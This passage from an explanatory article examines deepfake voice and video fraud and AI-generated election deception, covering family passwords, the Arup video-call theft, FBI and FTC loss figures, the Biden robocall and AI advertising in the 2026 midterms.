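Catching many more clones barely improves the listener's record, because the false alarms come from the far larger number of genuine calls. The example's 10% false-alarm rate is also optimistic, since listeners in the Barrington study wrongly flagged about a third of real voices. It is also unclear whether people can learn to detect clones better. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them.

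If clones became indistinguishable from real voices, a listener who flags 10% of real callers would also flag only 10% of clones, while the password would still stop 99% of them.

Even so, most callers who fail the password test in this example are forgetful relatives, so the sensible response is to hang up and call back. It also makes sense to ask for the password only when a caller wants money or secrets, because fakes should be more common among those calls. If 1 in 20 such calls used a cloned voice, about half of the callers who failed the test would be impostors. People should ask on every such call, however natural the voice sounds, because a listener who waits until something seems wrong will miss the best clones.

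Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, recommends confirming any sensitive request through a separate channel, such as by calling a phone number already on file, so that an impostor would have to control both channels. This protects even people who never agreed on a password, provided they do not use a number the caller has just given them.

Family passwords have weaknesses too. Xavier points out that criminals already trick people into revealing one-time security codes, and a family password is easier to exploit because it stays the same. A scammer could first call the grandson in his grandmother's voice and ask him to remind her of the password. A frightened parent may forget to ask for it, or accept the excuse that the caller is hurt and cannot think. A password also doesn't help when a stranger calls claiming to be a police officer or a lawyer. Xavier argues from security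 practice, and none of the experiments described here tested whether people under pressure remember to ask for the password.

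## Fraud and election deception recorded since 2023

When Mollick spoke to NPR in March 2023, few cases of harmful deepfakes were known in either fraud or politics. A few months earlier, the research firm Graphika had found the first known state-aligned influence operation to use deepfakes, in which pro-China bots on Facebook and Twitter shared news videos with AI-generated presenters. Graphika reported that the videos had attracted a few hundred views at most. In February, the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec made a fake video of President Biden announcing a draft to send Americans to Ukraine. Posobiec explained that AI had made it, but WHYY reported that many people shared it without saying so. Scammers were also using fake audio to pose as relatives in trouble, but the FBI did not yet count AI-related complaints separately.

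### The Arup video call

The best-known deepfake fraud since then took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. A finance employee received a message that appeared to be from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference where the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. They looked and sounded right, so the employee put the doubts aside and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

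Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the fake colleagues in advance from publicly available video and audio. The employee gave a short self-introduction in the meeting but had no real conversation with the others. The fake executives gave instructions, and the fraudsters sent further orders by message after the call. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed them. Asking one is probably a weaker defence now. In May 2025, scammers used a live deepfake to impersonate the head of the identity-checking company Veriff on a WhatsApp call, according to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms from AI.

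The Arup employee was right to be suspicious, but checked the request on a call the fraudsters had arranged. Phoning the chief financial officer on a known number would probably have prevented the loss, however good the fakes were.

### The FBI's first figures on AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 complaints "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so these figures cannot show whether AI fraud has grown since Mollick's warning.

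| Type of fraud, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of personal trust | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
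| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Some of these scams use fake videos of celebrities or executives, but others use AI only to write messages to thousands of potential victims. Victims lost just over $5 million to calls imitating a relative in distress, the danger behind Mollick's advice about family passwords. The FBI does not specify whether that sum includes distress calls made without a cloned voice.

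The category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Arup's loss equaled about 85% of all the AI-related losses that American victims reported in this category in 2025, so one or two large cases could greatly change the annual total.

A complaint is labeled "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence, whether or not an investigator has examined a recording and found a cloned voice. Some victims who mention AI may have guessed wrongly, or may have invested in a fake "AI trading" platform whose promoters used no deepfakes, and counting their complaints inflates the total. The total also misses victims who didn't mention a clone because they never suspected one. It is unclear from the complaints alone which error is larger.

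The FBI takes total investment losses of more than $8 billion as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the losses not reported as AI-related could also come from frauds that did not use AI. The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type is also incomplete, adding up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so the shares above are approximate.

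Many victims never report fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, estimated that older adults could have lost as much as $61.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2023, compared with the $1.9 billion they reported. For 2024 it recorded $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses across all ages, including $2.95 billion to impostors. The impostor figure covers anyone pretending to be a bank, an official, a business or a relative, with or without AI, so it is a poor measure of voice-cloning fraud.

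Industry forecasts are even less reliable. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, which would require growth of about a third every year. The FBI's total for all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, not far below that path. But losses labelled as AI-related account for at most about a tenth of that increase, so total losses could reach $40 billion without AI being the main cause.

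### What the incident database adds

The AI Incident Database gives details of individual cases that the official totals leave out. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviewed 108 incidents added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026 and described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". The Guardian reported on this analysis in February 2026. In the typical scheme, a fake politician, presenter or business leader endorses an investment in a social media advertisement. The video only has to be believable long enough for people to click, which takes them into a sales process that ends with a transfer of money.

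These schemes can reach many people. In one case, advertisements reportedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedish investors. A scam using a deepfake of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly cost a pensioner in Ontario nearly $1 million. Cases involving private individuals tend to involve smaller losses. A man in Washington reportedly lost $13,000 to a caller using his daughter's voice, and the owner of a play school in Indore, India, lost about $1,080 to a cloned voice.

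Most of the recorded fraud imitates famous people, although Mollick had been struck that someone could now make a deepfake "for anyone". One reason is probably commercial, since a scammer can show a single fake of Elon Musk to millions of potential victims, while a clone of somebody's daughter works only on people who know her. But journalists can also find public advertisements much more easily than private phone calls, so the database probably undercounts cloned relatives.

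In a much larger case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026 over a romance scam that allegedly took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 victims, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The report calls the technology "voice-cloning", while the database's title calls it "voice-changing software". The difference matters because a scammer who disguises their voice to play an invented lover is not impersonating anyone the victim knows. The group also began creating dating profiles in 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its voice software to the public.

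The database does not measure how common such frauds are. Atherton noted that the public record is always a fraction of what happens, and warned readers against treating the categories as measures of frequency. Scams made up 22 of the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 (20%) and 27 of the 148 added from May to July (18%). The lower share doesn't mean that fraud became less common, because Atherton had spent part of the summer searching older news coverage from Kosovo, which added a cluster of political fakes.

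### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. This was misleading because voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, the service Mollick had used, and that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

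Officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call, but investigators had no way to count how many stayed home because of it. Biden easily won the primary through write-in votes. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

### Simon and Altay's case against panic

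In 2023 and 2024, countries with nearly half of the world's population held elections, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argued that AI had mattered much less than feared, and far less than politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms. They had been sceptical before the elections too, so their view was not simply hindsight.

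Simon and Altay examine six common fears, including that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, make it more convincing, or leave people unsure what is real. They break the fear about quantity into three premises, all of which must hold for a large increase in fakes to affect an election.

The first premise is that AI will help people produce misinformation more than it helps them produce reliable information. Simon and Altay think this is hard to establish, because legitimate uses, such as helping a journalist summarise data, are harder to see than a viral fake. They still accept it for the sake of argument, and even assume that people will use AI only for misinformation, so the rest of their case doesn't depend on AI having any benefits.

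The second premise, which Simon and Altay consider the main obstacle, is that the fakes reach people and hold their attention. Voters already receive more political messages than they can follow, and most rely on a few sources they trust. People who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it, and the internet already offers them plenty. Someone who wants to mislead voters can also use an old photograph with a false caption or slow down a genuine video. More supply would matter only if existing falsehoods did not meet the demand. Simon and Altay accept that a fake could have more influence on a subject where little other information is available.

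Relying on trusted sources has a weakness, because a deepfake can imitate the source. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news report in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Viewers who trusted RTÉ had more reason to believe this than a post from a stranger. The real RTÉ could correct the story, though. Connolly won by a large margin, so the fake did not decide the election, but some voters may have believed it.

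The third premise is that people who see the fakes find them persuasive. Simon and Altay draw on research into political campaigns in general. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections, and nine new experiments gave the same result. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In a third study, researchers removed political advertisements from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how much participants liked the candidates.

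This is strong evidence that changing votes is difficult, but the experiments tested ordinary campaign messages. A convincing fake of a candidate admitting to a crime might have a larger effect than another advertisement about taxes. The Biden robocall misled voters about how voting worked and did not need to change their opinion of Biden. It also targeted a primary, where voters cannot rely on party loyalty to choose between candidates, whereas the finding of zero average effect applies to general elections.

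Another explanation for the quiet elections of 2024 is that safeguards and legislation limited the harm, as experts told the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, TikTok automatically labelled some AI content, and OpenAI banned political campaigning with its tools and stopped users from generating images of real people. If these measures worked, the elections were quiet partly because of the warnings that Simon and Altay consider exaggerated. The two explanations could both be partly right. If campaigns start using AI freely, the harm should grow if safeguards had been limiting it, whereas Simon and Altay's account implies that votes should still change very little.

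### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide a partial test, because campaigns began using AI on a large scale. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified at least 164 advertisements that campaigns and other groups had generated or enhanced with AI by early September. The project's researchers had found 220 by mid-October, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

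The multiple is so large mainly because the starting point was so low. It implies that advertisers spent only about $60,000 promoting AI advertisements in 2024. $187 million is still a small part of American campaign spending, which Simon and Altay put at more than $15 billion for the 2024 cycle. But the count is a minimum, since researchers can include only the advertisements they recognise as AI-made, and they are most likely to miss the most realistic undisclosed fakes.

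Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed inconsistent state laws. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so in June Citizens for Sanity could legally run AI ads against James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate. PolitiFact found that the ads had received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook.

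An impression means that an advertisement appeared on a screen. One person can account for several, and some viewers may have scrolled past without watching. A missing disclaimer does not prove that anyone was deceived. "Generated or enhanced" covers a wide range of uses, and some AI campaign videos are obvious fantasies. In Los Angeles, supporters of the mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt made videos that placed him and his opponents in scenes inspired by comic books. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described more misleading attack advertisements that showed candidates in compromising situations that had never happened.

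The midterms weaken Simon and Altay's argument about attention. An anonymous fake has to compete for viewers, but campaigns can pay to put theirs in front of voters, and political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements. The results do not yet weaken Simon and Altay's argument about persuasion, because spending and impressions do not measure changes in belief or votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* pointed to growing evidence that AI advertisements can backfire, and noted the widespread criticism of Andrew Cuomo for his AI advertisements about Zohran Mamdani during New York's 2025 mayoral race.

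Voters also see deepfakes outside campaign advertisements. In an August 2026 NPR story, *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, Veltman reported that fake clips of the late-night television hosts Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart were spreading on social media. Such clips are easier to make than many other deepfakes, probably because the hosts sit facing a camera and there are years of clean footage to copy. They may also be more disruptive, because late-night hosts regularly comment on politics and many viewers already trust them. Campaign spending totals do not include these clips, which cost nothing to post.

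### Why a deceived public is harder to count

The evidence shows real victims and large losses from fraud, but for elections it shows a sharp rise in fakes without a measured effect on votes. This is partly because fraud can succeed with a much smaller share of viewers. Suppose a million people watch a fake video and it persuades one in 1,000 to act as its maker wants. A fraudster would have 1,000 victims, who would lose $40 million in total at about $40,000 each, the average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints. A campaign with the same success rate would gain 1,000 votes, which matters only in a very close election.

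Fraud also leaves clearer evidence of its effects than election deception does. A fraud victim usually discovers the deception eventually, and the payment has a date and an amount. A voter may never learn that a video was fake, and the ballot is secret. Even voters who remember a fake cannot reliably say how they would have voted without it, because they also saw news reports, talked to friends and probably already preferred a party.

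Researchers can get around this by comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, but detecting small effects requires enormous samples. In an evenly divided electorate, a standard experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change of one percentage point in the vote, and nearly four million in each to detect a change of a tenth of a point, as in the example above. A fake could therefore decide a close race without any ordinary poll or experiment detecting it. For the same reason, a claim that a fake did change the result would be hard to prove.
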